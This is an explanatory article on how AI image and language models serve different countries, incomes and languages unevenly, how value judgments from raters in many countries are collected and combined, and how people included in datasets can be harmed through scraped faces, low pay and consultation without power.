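The filter raised scores on ImageNet and COCO, whose pictures come mostly from Western countries, and lowered them on all four of the more diverse tests. A developer who checked only the two popular tests would conclude that the filter had improved the model. The English-only model mistook the Milad Tower in Iran for the CN Tower in Canada, and São Paulo's cathedral for a basilica in Montreal.

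The English-only model was also less accurate for poorer households. Its accuracy on Dollar Street was 29.9% for the lowest income group and 62.4% for the highest, a gap of 32.5 points. Worldwide data narrowed the gap to 27.4 points. (These scores are lower than those of Meta's models partly because the method differs.) On MaRVL, worldwide data helped with Indonesian, Turkish and Chinese concepts but made little difference for Tamil and Swahili ones.

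Pouget and colleagues found that developers can avoid some of the trade-off by training on worldwide data first and finishing with a short period on English data. This maintained the ImageNet score and still improved landmark recognition. A model trained in the reverse order never fully caught up on the diverse tests.

Translating captions into English before filtering the data also helps. Developers often use an automatic filter to keep only the pictures that best match their captions. *Multilingual Diversity Improves Vision-Language Representations* (2024) reports that translating all captions before this step raised accuracy on GeoDE by 4.2% on average and by 5.5% for Africa, the region that gained most.

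### Ten times as much data

If English filters remove too much, perhaps developers should collect far more of the web. *Scaling Pre-training to One Hundred Billion Data for Vision Language Models* (Wang, Alabdulmohsin and colleagues, 2025) compared models trained on 10 billion and 100 billion different pictures, without a language filter and with the same amount of computing. The extra data did not significantly change results on established tests such as ImageNet, but it significantly improved results on tests of cultural diversity.

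Most of that improvement was in guessing where a photo came from, which is of little use to a family if the system can't recognise the objects in their home. The largest model's accuracy at naming the country of a Dollar Street photo rose from 40.9% to 46.3%, while its accuracy at naming the object rose only from 51.4% to 52.6%.

The extra data also did little for the gap between rich and poor homes, which narrowed by about a point for the smallest and largest models and widened slightly for the middle one. These changes on Dollar Street are too small and inconsistent to support Wang and colleagues' description of the overall pattern as an improvement in fairness. Increasing the share of neglected languages had a clearer effect. Seven languages, including Bengali, Swahili and Telugu, made up 0.8% of the data. Raising each to 1% improved the model's results in those languages and slightly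 lowered them in more common ones.

Meta FAIR's *Meta CLIP 2* (2025) shows a similar pattern with pictures and captions in 329 languages. Training on worldwide data instead of only English captions raised accuracy on landmarks from 52.8% to 69.0%, but on Dollar Street only from 37.2% to 37.9%. The worldwide model was also trained on more than twice as many examples. When Meta FAIR kept the number of examples the same, accuracy on landmarks still reached 65.8%, while accuracy on Dollar Street did not improve, so more varied data explains most of the gain on landmarks. With more examples and a large enough model, the ImageNet score rose as well, so covering more of the world need not make a model worse in English.

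Landmarks may benefit more because tourists and residents post pictures of them labelled with the landmarks' names. Ramaswamy and colleagues point out that people have little reason to upload photos of mundane things, and the poorest homes may have no internet connection. More web data cannot supply pictures that nobody posted, which is a reason to commission photographs even when web data is plentiful.

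Part of the remaining gap may come from the test itself. To use ImageNet's categories, researchers have to match each Dollar Street label to one of them. *Does Progress On Object Recognition Benchmarks Improve Real-World Generalization?* (2023) pairs "drinking water" with "water bottle" and "washing clothes/cleaning" with "washing machine". If a family washes clothes in a basin, a model that correctly answers "basin" gets no credit. *Culture Affordance Atlas* (2025) instead describes items by what they do, so a bed and a straw mat can both count as objects for sleeping. This problem was smaller in the study by DeVries and colleagues because people judged whether the guesses fitted the item, though all of those judges lived in the United States.

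### Tests written by local experts

A translated test keeps the cultural content of the original. MMLU, a popular American collection of exam questions, includes many about US law and history, and these would remain in a Yoruba translation. In 2024 Shivalika Singh and colleagues, several of whom had worked on Aya, estimated that 28% of MMLU's questions require culturally specific knowledge. Of the questions that require knowledge of a place, about 85% concern North America or Europe.

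A test can also use many languages without covering many ways of life. Pouget and colleagues examined one such test, Crossmodal-3600, which has pictures from 36 language regions with captions by native speakers. Most of the non-Western pictures looked like tourist photos, and 12 of the 100 from the Arab world showed cars. When the captions were in English, models trained on English data did about as well as models trained on worldwide data.

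OpenAI released IndQA, a test of AI models, in November 2025. For the test, 261 experts in India wrote 2,278 questions in 12 languages about subjects such as food, literature, law and religion. For each question, they also wrote an ideal answer and a list of points that a good answer should or should not include, and other experts reviewed the questions. A model graded the tested models' answers against these lists. The best model at the time, GPT-5, scored 34.9%.

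OpenAI kept only questions that most of its strongest models had failed. This leaves room to measure progress but makes the test unusually hard, especially for OpenAI's own models, so GPT-5's score does not mean that it gets two thirds of ordinary questions about India wrong. The questions also differ between languages, so a higher score in Hindi than in Odia would not show that a model is better at Hindi.

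*INCLUDE-2.0* (Romanou, Grandury and colleagues, 2026) contains more than 220,000 questions in 91 languages, 32 of them African. The researchers took them from tests that local institutions had already written, such as school exams and driving tests. Native speakers checked the questions, and groups including Masakhane helped to find contributors. The researchers separate widely documented facts about a place, such as major historical events, from facts recorded mainly in local sources, such as the names of traditional instruments.

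All the models they tested did worse on the local facts. Gemini 3.5 Flash, the best overall, correctly answered 86.4% of questions about widely documented facts and 75.2% of those about local ones. When the team translated the local questions into English, its score fell to 63.3%. Some of that drop may be due to poor translation, but it also suggests that some of a model's local knowledge is easier to retrieve in the local language. If so, an English-only test would underestimate that knowledge.

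For 13.6% of the regional questions, the models as a group did no better than guessing in either language. Among countries with many questions, this share was highest in Ghana and Nigeria. The models seem never to have learned the facts these questions test, so better language skills probably would not fix the failures. Developers who want to fix them can use these results to decide where to look for data.

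A country's wealth does not guarantee that AI systems will work well for it, however. In *EuraGovExam* (2026), a test built from civil service exams, Gemini 3 Pro scored 96.1% on Taiwan's questions and 31.3% on Japan's, although Japan has plenty of text and photographs. The exams may differ in difficulty, and page layout may also have mattered because the models had to read each question from an image.

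Knowledge from text does not always carry over to pictures. *Tanawpamana* (2026) found that models recalled facts about heritage sites in the Philippines much more reliably from a site's name than from a photo of it. A visitor who has a photo but doesn't know the site's name would get less help than the models' text scores suggest.

### What a country's score hides

Suppose 80% of a country's people live in cities, where a model recognises 90% of household objects, and 20% live in villages, where it recognises 60%. National accuracy is 84%. A company then pays city residents for thousands of photos, and accuracy in the cities rises to 95%. National accuracy rises to 88%, though accuracy in the villages is still 60%. If the company tests the model only on photos from the same city residents, it will report 95%.

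A dataset could include every country and still leave out the poor in all of them. This can easily happen when projects recruit through an app, because they reach people who have phones and time to use them. DeVries and colleagues found that income seemed to matter beyond its connection with geography. Reporting results by income, region and language within each country would reveal such gaps, but few datasets record enough about their contributors.

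Results can also differ between countries that share a language. Romanou and colleagues found that asking about a country in Spanish rather than English helped more for Cuba and Bolivia than for Panama and Uruguay. The best model overall came first in only 55 of the 91 languages, although most of its losses in the others were not statistically significant. A hospital in Bolivia that chose a model by its average score in Spanish might not get the best one for its patients.

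Making a system more accurate also doesn't settle what it should be used for. Suppose the lender with 90 loans asks applicants for photos of their homes and uses them to estimate wealth. More training pictures from poor households would help its model recognise that a straw mat is a bed. This might correct some unfair refusals, but it would also make poor applicants easier to identify and turn away. The people who supplied the training pictures would have no say in whether sleeping on a mat should count against an applicant.

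## How are value judgments from many countries collected and combined?

Two raters can disagree about whether something is "offensive" or "unsafe", or which of two answers is "better", without either being mistaken. For example, they may agree about what a joke about arranged marriage means and who told it, but differ about whether it is offensive because they differ about what people should have to put up with. This is different from labeling a photo of soap as cheese, which is a factual mistake that someone could confirm by visiting the home where the photo was taken.

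Developers often treat raters' value judgments as facts, both when they train a reward model on raters' choices and when they test a model against raters' verdicts. If two of three raters find a joke harmless, the developer may record only "harmless" and mark a model wrong for agreeing with the third rater.

### Many ratings of the same conversation

Most projects use three to five raters per conversation, which is too few to show whether groups of people disagree. In *DICES Dataset*, Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues (2023) used far more raters to judge conversations in which people had tried to provoke a chatbot into an unsafe reply. One group of 123 Americans all rated the same 350 conversations. Another 173 raters, in India and the United States, each rated some of 990 more, so that each conversation received 60 to 70 ratings. The raters answered up to 24 questions about harm, bias, misinformation,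 politics and company policy, and a "yes" to any of them counted as "unsafe".

In the American set, 33% of the ratings were "unsafe" and just over 60% were "safe". The majority of raters disagreed with in-house safety experts on 34% of the conversations, and in most of these cases the expert chose "unsafe" and the majority "safe". A developer who relied on majority votes would pass many replies that the experts would stop. But the experts also write the guidelines for raters, so their verdicts may reflect company policy more than what the public finds harmful.

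For the American set, Aroyo and colleagues aimed for equal numbers of people from each combination of three age groups and four ethnic groups. This makes it easier to compare, for example, young Black and young white Americans, but the pool does not represent the US population.

### Preferences in live conversations

In *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024) let participants choose what to discuss with chatbots. In late 2023 they recruited 1,500 people born in 75 countries and asked about their backgrounds and values. Each person was then asked to hold two conversations on any subject, two on something important to them and two on something that people around them argue about. Up to four of 21 models answered the opening message, and the participant rated each answer on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect". The participant then continued the conversation with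 the highest-rated model. The study produced 8,011 conversations.

The models' ranking depended on who rated them. One Llama model fell seven places among participants in Asia, and a Mistral model rose seven places among those in Africa. These shifts are weak evidence of differences between continents, because the sample covered few countries in most regions and even random groups of 100 people produced noticeably different rankings.

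People also disagreed when they had asked the same thing, as when seven religious and seven non-religious participants all asked whether God exists. Differences in subject therefore cannot explain all the differences in ratings. Participants also preferred longer answers and disliked refusals, which has little to do with values, but features such as length and refusal explained only 6% of the variation in scores.

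### Preferences depend on the options

Raters can only choose among the answers they see. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2025) examines how much this matters. For the study, the polling company YouGov surveyed 15,000 people in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India, who chose between four answers to everyday requests, such as help with writing or travel. Two answers leaned in opposite directions, for example one towards traditional values and the other towards secular values. The third was balanced, and the fourth was a Llama model's normal reply.

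Preferences varied widely within each country but differed little between countries. National differences found in surveys about religion or authority may hardly matter for practical requests, such as a packing list.

The researchers also gave the requests to 21 models. In English, almost all the models' answers leaned towards secular values and self-expression, which matched only 41% of the participants' preferences. That figure excludes every case in which a participant chose the normal Llama reply, so it is not the share of people the models would satisfy.

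When a developer collects four answers from a model in the usual way, raters may have no traditional answer to choose. On average, only 15% of these sets contained one. Asking the model to write four answers at once "that represent diverse values" raised the share to 60%.

The more varied answers made training much more effective. Zhang and colleagues trained a large Llama model to give more traditional answers and scored it against the original, so 50% would mean no change. A standard training method reached 53% with ordinary answers from 21 models and 82% with deliberately varied answers from a single model. An AI judge both picked the preferred answers for training and scored the results, so the experiment shows that a model can learn this preference, but not that traditional users would like the new answers.

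Meta, where most of the team worked, used the method to build a public dataset called Community Alignment. It contains 233,319 comparisons by 3,603 people in the same five countries. Two thirds of the comparisons are in languages other than English. At least ten people judged each of 2,582 prompts, so researchers can see how opinions differ on the same question.

### Value sets from Sri Lanka and Indonesia

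A team can also start with one country and ask which values its people hold. *LKValues* (Muthugala, Supryadi and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 205 volunteers online in Sinhala, Tamil and English about 51 candidate values, and kept the 40 that more than half of respondents endorsed. Nearly all (97%) endorsed respect for elders. The 11 rejected values included peace (32%), democracy (11%) and opposition to corruption (8%).

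Many Sri Lankan respondents rated "political freedom" as unimportant when the survey used that term, but supported it more strongly when a question described a situation. The low scores may therefore reflect the wording rather than a lack of concern for democracy, but the 50% cut-off still removed these values from the list that the team used to train and test models.

To make training data, the team had an AI model turn Sri Lankan news stories into about 150,000 examples, each explaining how a situation supports one of the 40 values. Training on these, mixed with general Sinhala examples, raised a small Qwen model's score on a 1,000-question test from 61% to 86%. A lighter form of the same training lowered an Aya model's score from 73% to 57%. Gemma-4-31B scored 95% without this training. Muthugala and colleagues accept that most of the values are not unique to Sri Lanka. Gemma's score suggests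 that a model can do well on the test with widely shared values and good Sinhala.

*Pancasila-Dilemmas* (Supryadi, Irfan and colleagues, 2026) contains 1,834 dilemmas, each with four defensible options and no correct answer. Pancasila is Indonesia's founding ideology, and its five principles concern religion, humanity, unity, democracy and social justice. The team used GPT-4o to create the dilemmas from 2024 news stories, and five Indonesians answered each one. A model's score on a dilemma is the share of those five people who chose the model's option. Always choosing the most popular option would score an average of 0.616. The best of 50 models, GPT-5.4, scored 0.515.

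The dataset preserves minority answers, but the score still rewards matching the largest group's answer. Five people are also too few to show how opinion divides within a country. If Indonesians were split evenly between two options, five people picked at random would divide 4–1 or 5–0 three times out of eight.

### Whom the samples miss

| Project | Participants | How well they represent their countries |
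|---|---|---|
| DICES | 123 in the US; 173 in the US and India | Chosen to allow comparisons between groups, not to match a population |
| PRISM | 1,500 | Roughly match the census on age, gender and ethnicity in the UK and US only |
| YouGov survey | 15,000 | Match each country on age, gender, education and region |
| Community Alignment | 3,603 | A subset of 2,215 roughly matches on age, gender and ethnicity, but not education |
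| LKValues | 205 | Volunteers, including 162 Sinhalese and only three Burghers |
| Pancasila-Dilemmas | 185 | From eight regions and 17 ethnic groups, but only five people per question |

Quotas and weights cannot make up for people whom an online project never reaches. If a panel has too few rural women, researchers can correct their share by counting each of them twice. But the women on the panel have internet access, and their answers may differ from those of rural women who don't.

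Meta tried to match its raters to each country's users of generative AI. In India, 69% of the raters were men, 74% were under 35 and more than 80% had a degree. Raters over 55 struggled with the software and needed help by video call. All the instructions were in English, so even the people who rated in Hindi knew some English. PRISM also included only English speakers.

The Sri Lankan team reports margins of error for its percentages, but the formula assumes a random sample, so the margins don't account for the difference between people who volunteer for an online survey about values and people who don't.

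### One reply, four results

Even with perfect samples, researchers would still have to decide how to combine them. Suppose 1,000 raters judge whether a chatbot's reply is acceptable. Of the 900 raters in country A, 80% accept it, and of the 100 in country B, 10% do. Country B has four times as many people as country A.

| Rule | Calculation | Share who accept the reply |
|---|---|---|
| Count every rater once | (720 + 10) ÷ 1,000 | 73% |
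| Count each country equally | (80% + 10%) ÷ 2 | 45% |
| Weight countries by population | 0.2 × 80% + 0.8 × 10% | 24% |
| Use the least satisfied country | B's share | 10% |

If a developer labels a reply "acceptable" when more than half of people accept it, this reply passes under the first rule and fails under the others, even though the raters' answers are the same in every row. If w is the weight given to A, the combined share is 0.8w + 0.1(1 − w), and the label changes when w passes 4/7, or about 57%.

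Counting every rater equally is the rule developers can most easily apply without noticing they have chosen one. If a developer finds 90% of its raters in country A, then A gets 90% of the weight. That weighting might be reasonable if 90% of users also lived in A, but it would give no say to people in country B who are affected by the system without using it.

Counting countries equally gives one Icelander as much influence as thousands of Indians. Weighting by population treats individuals equally, but lets large countries outvote small ones. It also makes the result depend heavily on B's 100 raters. Even if they were a random sample, the margin of error on B's 10% would be about 6 percentage points.

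Scoring a reply by its approval rate in the least satisfied country applies Rawls's maximin rule. This protects B from A's majority, but it gives every group a veto, including a group that objects to a reply for treating Dalits as equals. The result also depends on how finely the developer divides people, because with enough small groups, one will have a very low approval rate by chance.

The Sri Lankan list used the first rule. Of the 205 respondents, 162 were Sinhalese, so a value could have passed with the support of 64% of the Sinhalese respondents and nobody else.

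To test how a group's size and makeup affect which model it picks, Kirk and colleagues repeatedly drew small groups from their American sample, let each group pick its favourite model, and measured how well that model suited other people. Smaller groups were more likely to pick a model that the population liked less. Models picked by groups of 100 white Americans suited the whole population better on average than models picked by representative groups of the same size, but they suited non-white Americans worse.

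### Is the disagreement just carelessness?

A rater who clicks without reading will also disagree with other raters, so some apparent differences in values may be noise. But random clicking tends to hide differences between groups. Suppose that a fifth of the raters in groups A and B choose at random. Measured acceptance falls from 80% to 74% in A and rises from 10% to 18% in B, so the gap shrinks from 70 points to 56. Carelessness concentrated in one country can create a gap, and so can a bad translation.

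Researchers look for signs of carelessness that do not depend on a person's opinions. Meta showed raters a request with four answers, only one of which was relevant. For example, a request for a school science essay might also come with a recipe, a joke and advice on booking a cruise. Meta also asked raters to explain many of their choices in writing, had staff check a sample of the explanations, and removed more than 350 people for repeated failures. Aroyo and colleagues looked for raters who worked suspiciously fast or gave every conversation the same label, and removed 19 of the 123 raters in an American pool and 13 of the 173 in another pool.

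Removing people because they disagree with the majority would defeat the purpose of a diverse sample. Even a check that looks neutral, such as excluding anyone who gives all 350 conversations the same label, can remove someone who sincerely thinks none of them is unsafe. Ghafouri and colleagues found that removing inconsistent raters can reverse majority verdicts, which is another reason to publish results with and without the excluded people.

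Agreement statistics alone cannot show whether people sincerely disagree or answered carelessly. In the Indonesian study, agreement was between 0.17 and 0.19 on a scale where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is complete agreement. Supryadi and colleagues expected a low figure because the dilemmas are matters of opinion, but careless answers would also produce one. Asking the same people again a few weeks later would help, because a sincere opinion is more likely to stay the same than a random click. Checking whether a difference between groups reappears in a new sample would also help. Aroyo and colleagues acknowledge that they have not fully separated sincere disagreement from error.

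### Alternatives to a single label

A developer can keep the whole distribution, recording that 80% of A and 10% of B accept the reply. Aroyo and colleagues describe work by Davani and co-authors, who trained one system to predict each rater's label separately and got better results on subjective tasks such as detecting hate speech. A developer with such a system can see who is likely to object to a reply. The chatbot still has to give a reply, so someone must eventually choose a weighting rule.

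A and B could also have different models. The Llama and Qwen experiments show that training can shift a model towards chosen values, but the Aya result shows that the same data can make a model worse. Separate models would still go against the views of the 20% of people in A who reject the reply and the 10% in B who accept it. The YouGov survey suggests that this disagreement would be large for everyday requests, because most of the variation is within countries.

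Models can instead adapt to individuals. Zhang and colleagues showed a Llama model ten examples of preferred answers, without retraining it. Even with deliberately varied answers to choose from, this raised its score for traditional values only to 59%, compared with 82% for retraining. The same method raised its score for self-expression to 86%.

Developers could also let users choose between several models or settings. PRISM supports offering a choice, because even the most popular model had at most a 45% chance of being an American participant's favourite of the four offered. But Kirk and colleagues warn that people may want things that are bad for them or for others, such as a chatbot that seems human. Many users will also never change the default. And choice does not help a loan applicant, because the bank chooses the model.

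Deliberation lets people change their minds before anyone counts their answers. In a deliberative poll, a sample of the public reads balanced information, discusses it in small groups, questions experts and answers the same survey before and after. The Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *Navigating the Future of AI* covers the lab's second such forum on AI with Meta. An earlier one, about virtual worlds, involved more than 6,300 people from 32 countries. Discussion can show which disagreements come from missing information, but confident speakers may sway a group, and the organisers choose the questions and the briefing material.

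### What developers changed after asking the public

In 2023 Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit, asked about 1,000 people, all of them American, to propose and vote on rules for a chatbot. Anthropic trained an experimental model on the resulting rules. The model performed about as well as one trained on the company's own principles, and showed less bias on a test covering nine social characteristics. Anthropic later added just one principle from the exercise, on respect for disability rights, to the constitution for its Claude 3 models.

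OpenAI's 2025 exercise was more international, covering 19 countries. Participants largely agreed with the Model Spec, the company's written rules for its models, on honesty and fairness. They disagreed with it more on political and sexual content and on criticism of conspiracy theories. OpenAI used two methods to turn these disagreements into proposed rules. In one, an AI model suggested changes and tested whether they would bring the rules closer to participants' rankings. In the other, a researcher read the responses and drafted changes, and a model checked them against participants' written reasons.

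Some of the changes OpenAI adopted clarified rules that already allowed what participants wanted. The company did not check with participants whether the proposals matched what they had meant. Its reviewers also considered risks that participants had not been asked to weigh, such as mass political manipulation. Those risks are a fair reason to reject a popular proposal, but the company decided how much they mattered.

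The exercise did not solve the problem of A and B. OpenAI concentrated on preferences that participants shared and left cultural divides for later research. A third of the participants lived in the United States, so the overall agreement of 80% could also result from 94% agreement there and 73% elsewhere. OpenAI has suggested that it might one day offer several default settings based on different values.

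The Collective Intelligence Project's *Global Dialogues* cover more countries. These surveys take place every two months and have also asked whether people think AI is conscious, according to AI for Humanity's newsletter *Sigmund Droid*. The project's *Built on Shared Knowledge* describes the eighth survey, which was about how to share the wealth that AI creates. The project says that one round surveyed a "stratified representative sample" of 1,000 people from around 70 countries. That is an average of about 14 people per country, which may be enough for a rough picture of world opinion but not to compare Kenya with Peru.

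The project aims to inform particular decisions about AI and publishes its data for others to build on. More than 400 people from over 30 countries registered for a 2025 competition to turn the data into charts and tests for AI models, according to OpenAI, which helped judge the entries. These tests could eventually affect how companies train their models, but much less directly than the Anthropic and OpenAI exercises, where the company that asked the questions also controlled the rules.

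## Can being included in a dataset harm the people included?

Many people in datasets do not know that they are taking part, unlike the people whom Anthropic and OpenAI asked about rules for chatbots. *Power to the People?* (2022) describes how companies harvest data from people who are only using social media, and argues that nobody can participate in something without knowing it.

Inclusion can harm people in at least four ways. A company may take people's data without meaningful consent, or build a system that lets the police watch them more closely. Labelling work may pay badly or damage the workers' health. And a company may ask people for advice, ignore it, and then claim their support.

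### Family photos in a face database

In 2019 IBM released Diversity in Faces, a dataset meant to make face recognition fairer. Merler, Ratha and colleagues (2019) found in *Diversity in Faces* that lighter-skinned people made up more than 80% of the faces in six of eight earlier collections. To study how faces vary, they took about 970,000 faces from a public collection of Flickr photos and added measurements such as the distances between features, skin colour, and estimated age and gender.

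Price (2019) reports in *Millions of Flickr Photos Were Scraped to Train Facial Recognition Software* that neither the photographers nor the people in the photos had expressly agreed to this use. IBM relied on Creative Commons licences, with which photographers let others reuse their pictures without a fee. But such a licence deals with the photographer's copyright, so it does not establish that a wedding guest consented to having her face measured. Harvey (2021), in *IBM Diversity in Faces*, analysed a sample of the pictures and found "party", "family", "wedding" and "friends" among the ten most frequent tags. Many of the licences also required IBM to credit the photographer, but it did not.

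IBM said that it gave only verified researchers access to the dataset and that anyone could opt out. Opting out required photographers to email links to their pictures, but IBM did not publish the usernames of the people whose pictures it had used, so few people could easily find out that they were included.

An Illinois law has restricted the collection of face measurements since 2008. It allows damages of $1,000 for each negligent violation and $5,000 for each intentional one. In 2020, Illinois resident Steven Vance sued IBM under this law in *Vance v. International Business Machines Corporation*. Google had also used the dataset, and Biometric Update's *Google settles biometric data privacy lawsuit over attempts to weed out bias* reports that Google settled a similar case on undisclosed terms. Amazon and Microsoft won their cases in 2022 because too little of what they did with the photos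 took place in Illinois. Most people in the dataset had no comparable law under which to sue.

### Five dollars for a face

Approaching people in person doesn't guarantee consent either. In 2019 Google wanted more varied faces for its Pixel phones' face recognition. Route Fifty's *How an Attempt at Correcting Bias in Tech Goes Wrong* (2019) recounts a New York Daily News investigation, which reported that contractors offered people $5 gift cards for face scans. The contractors allegedly had daily quotas and were told to prioritize people with dark skin.

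Fortune's *Why did Google offer black people $5 to harvest their faces?* (2019) describes how Google's contractors asked people to play a "selfie game" in which they followed a dot on a phone screen while the phone recorded them. Workers for the recruitment firm Randstad approached students and homeless people, many of whom later said they had not understood what was happening. One worker said the team was told to hide that the phone was taking video, according to Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Google suspends controversial project that scans face of homeless people & students*. Google replied that it had told contractors to be truthful, and suspended the project. The Star's *Google admits ‘dark skin’ face scan project violated internal policy* (2019) reports that Google later admitted the project had broken company rules.

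Google had a good reason to want these faces, since a phone that fails to recognise its Black owners works less well for them than for other customers. But the quotas put the burden of fixing this on the people the phones had served badly, and a homeless person may find it hard to turn down even $5.

### When better recognition helps the police

A system can also harm people who agreed to help improve it. Suppose 1,000 members of a minority attend a protest, and police software can identify 60% of them, compared with 95% of people from the majority. Training the software on more varied pictures raises the minority's figure to 95%. This closes the accuracy gap, but it also lets the police identify 350 more of the protesters.

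The best-documented case of a state using face recognition against a minority is China's treatment of the Uyghurs, a mostly Muslim people. In 2019 the New York Times reported that police in several Chinese cities used software that picked out Uyghurs by their appearance. In one city, Sanmenxia, the software checked 500,000 times in a month whether people were Uyghurs. CloudWalk, a Chinese company, advertised a system that could raise an alarm when more Uyghurs appeared in a neighbourhood.

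By 2018 CloudWalk had agreed to supply face recognition to Zimbabwe's government. Foreign Policy reported that the company expected to receive pictures of Zimbabweans in return, which would help its software recognise people with darker skin. It is unclear how many pictures it received or whether they improved the software, so the case is better evidence of why a surveillance company would want diverse data than of what happens when it gets the data.

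People can also help such companies without knowing it. IGPA's *How Photos of Your Kids Are Powering Surveillance Technology* describes a mother who posted photos of her children on Flickr in 2005 and mostly forgot about the post. Years later the children were in MegaFace, a database of nearly 700,000 people that dozens of companies have downloaded. One of those companies was SenseTime, which the United States put on a trade blacklist in 2019 over the repression of Uyghurs.

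### What raters earn and what they see

In January 2023 Time magazine reported that Kenyan workers earned less than $2 an hour labelling descriptions of violence and sexual abuse to help OpenAI build a filter for ChatGPT. In 2025 the labour rights group Equidem published interviews with more than 100 data labellers and content moderators in countries including Colombia, Ghana and Kenya, and recorded about 60 cases of serious psychological harm, such as depression and post-traumatic stress disorder.

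The Guardian reported in December 2024 that a psychiatrist had diagnosed PTSD in more than 140 former moderators who were suing Facebook's owner Meta and its contractor in Kenya. Because they were suing and had volunteered for assessment, the number doesn't measure how common PTSD is among moderators. Moderators also remove posts rather than train models, though both jobs can involve hours of looking at abuse.

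Data workers in rich countries can be poorly paid too. A 2025 survey of 160 American data workers, by a union and the advocacy group TechEquity, found that median pay was $15 an hour and that about a quarter of respondents relied on public assistance. The sample was not random, but the Guardian reported similar starting pay, $16 an hour, for contractors who rated answers from Google's Gemini. Mercor, which recruits professionals such as doctors and lawyers to train models, said in 2025 that it paid more than $85 an hour on average.

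A company that recruits raters in Nairobi to include more of the world's values gets opinions it lacked, and it can get them cheaply. If it pays Kenyans a tenth of what it pays Americans for the same judgements, it treats their time as worth less even though it needs their opinions. Unequal pay in dollars can be defensible because living costs differ, but a local minimum wage is a low standard for work that can make people ill.

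### Consultation without power

*Participation is not a Design Fix for Machine Learning* (Sloane, Moss and colleagues, 2020) distinguishes three kinds of participation. In participation as work, people supply data or labels, sometimes without noticing, as when Google Maps uses their movements to predict traffic. In participation as consultation, a company asks for people's views in a workshop or other short project. Participation as justice requires a long partnership that benefits both sides. *Participation in the age of foundation models* (2024) adds that in such a partnership the community helps decide whether to build the model at all.

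Sloane and colleagues call it "participation-washing" when projects use the language of partnership to disguise exploitation or decisions that others have already made. In 2018 Sidewalk Labs, a sister company of Google, consulted Indigenous people about a sensor-filled district it planned to build in Toronto. Duke Redbird, an elder who had taken part, complained in 2019 that the company's plan included none of the group's 14 recommendations.

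Companies have a financial reason to stop at consultation. Software is profitable because a company can sell it in new places at little extra cost, while a partnership costs money in every place. A company might consult 30 people in Nairobi, then sell the same product in Lagos and Lima without asking anyone there. *Power to the People?* describes a precedent from the 1970s and 1980s, when large American companies took up participatory design to make better office products at lower cost, and the participants did not have to gain anything from it.

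Consulting people without giving them power over the decision can still be worthwhile, but presenting their advice as consent is an abuse. OpenAI kept the final say when it consulted 1,000 participants, but it still learned something from them and published which proposals it had rejected.

### An image collection based on consent

Sony's Fair Human-Centric Image Benchmark (FHIBE) is the most thorough attempt so far to collect diverse pictures of people without these harms. *Fair human-centric image dataset for ethical AI benchmarking* (Xiang, Andrews and colleagues, 2025) describes its 10,318 images of 1,981 people from 81 countries and areas. Developers may use the images to test models for bias, but not for ordinary training.

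| | Diversity in Faces | FHIBE |
|---|---|---|
| Images | About 970,000 | 10,318 |
| Source | Flickr | Adults who submitted photos of themselves |
| Consent of the people shown | None sought | Signed form |
| Payment to them | None | Median of 12 times the local minimum wage |
| Age and similar details | Estimated from the photo | Reported by the person |
| Removal | Photographer or subject has to find the photo first | On request at any time, with no loss of payment |

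Before signing, people learned what the pay range was, that Sony would publish their pictures, and that somebody might misuse the pictures, such as in deepfakes. Sony also told the recruiting companies not to reward people for signing up others, because the rewards might have led them to pressure those others. When strangers appeared in the background, the team used an image generator to paint over them and checked each result by hand.

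Hutiri and Hoag (2025), in *Fair Human-Centric Image Benchmark (FHIBE) Datasheet*, set out what happens when someone withdraws:

1. The person writes to Sony, which confirms their identity and what they want removed.
2. Sony deletes the pictures and details from its own records and publishes a new version without them, within 30 days.
3. Sony emails everyone who downloaded the old version and tells them to delete it.

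If possible, Sony replaces the missing picture with one of a similar person.

These safeguards limited the size of the dataset. Of the 28,703 images the team collected, it rejected 6,868 for poor quality or breaking the project's rules and 5,855 for problems with consent or copyright forms. It removed another 3,848 because the person who submitted them might not be the person pictured. Collecting the images cost about $308,500, and checks, legal work and the website cost about $450,000. The total was about $74 per published image, not counting the time of the 25 Sony staff who worked on the project. GeoDE, the collection of household objects, cost $1.08 per image. Even without the fixed costs, a dataset as large as Diversity in Faces, collected with consent, would cost about $29 million at FHIBE's rates.

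The recruiting companies paid more for people who were hard to find, such as older people, which gave others a reason to send in strangers' photos. After the first round of removals, the team searched online for 400 of the remaining 2,017 people and found 14, or 3.5%, whom it then excluded. If the rate was the same among the 1,617 it did not search for, about 57 people with similar warning signs remained. Some may have posted their own photos online, but others may never have agreed to be in the dataset.

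The set also misses many poor people. Africa supplied 44.7% of the images, but the world's low-income countries supplied only 0.3%, and participants had to pass an English test. Sony's project took consent the most seriously, but it excluded residents of mainland China and of four American states, including Illinois, which has the best-known protection for face data.

### Data that belongs to a community

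Each person in FHIBE gave consent individually, but a language or a traditional story belongs to many people at once. In 2019 the Global Indigenous Data Alliance published the CARE principles for such cases: collective benefit, authority to control, responsibility and ethics. Under these principles, people should benefit from data about them and decide how others use it. Those who use the data must show how they support the community, and must put its rights and wellbeing first at every stage. The Alliance meant CARE to complement an earlier set of principles, FAIR, which encourages scientists to make data easy to find and reuse but doesn't require that it benefit the people it came from.

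Te Hiku Media, a Māori broadcaster in the far north of New Zealand, puts similar ideas into practice. In 2018 it invited people to read sentences aloud in Māori, and about 2,500 people recorded more than 300 hours in ten days. Te Hiku used the recordings to build its own speech recognition system, which had a reported accuracy of 92% by 2024.

Te Hiku did not release the recordings under an open licence because its leaders feared that foreign companies would use them to sell the language back to Māori, whose parents and grandparents had often been punished for speaking it at school. Its Kaitiakitanga licence is named after the Māori word for guardianship, and Te Hiku acts as the data's guardian rather than its owner. Outsiders need permission to use the data, and the benefits should return to the Māori people.

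Newer African licences are more explicit about what data users give in return. Researchers at the University of Pretoria and their partners developed the Nwulite Obodo Open Data License, which lets people in developing countries use the data much as they would under an open licence. Users in rich countries have to agree on something to give back. Under the Esethu licence, from the South African company Lelapa AI, outside companies pay for access, and the money funds more speech recordings.

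A community also needs somewhere to publish its data on terms it sets. Mozilla Data Collective opened in November 2025 with more than 30,000 hours of volunteers' speech in about 300 languages, according to Axios' *Mozilla establishes AI data-sharing collective* (2025). SiliconANGLE's *Mozilla Data Collective seeks to build AI’s data economy around trust* (2026) describes it as a marketplace built around consent and community ownership. The Mozilla Foundation (2026) announced in May that uploaders could require developers to request access, and that a payment system would follow.

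### Can anyone take their data back?

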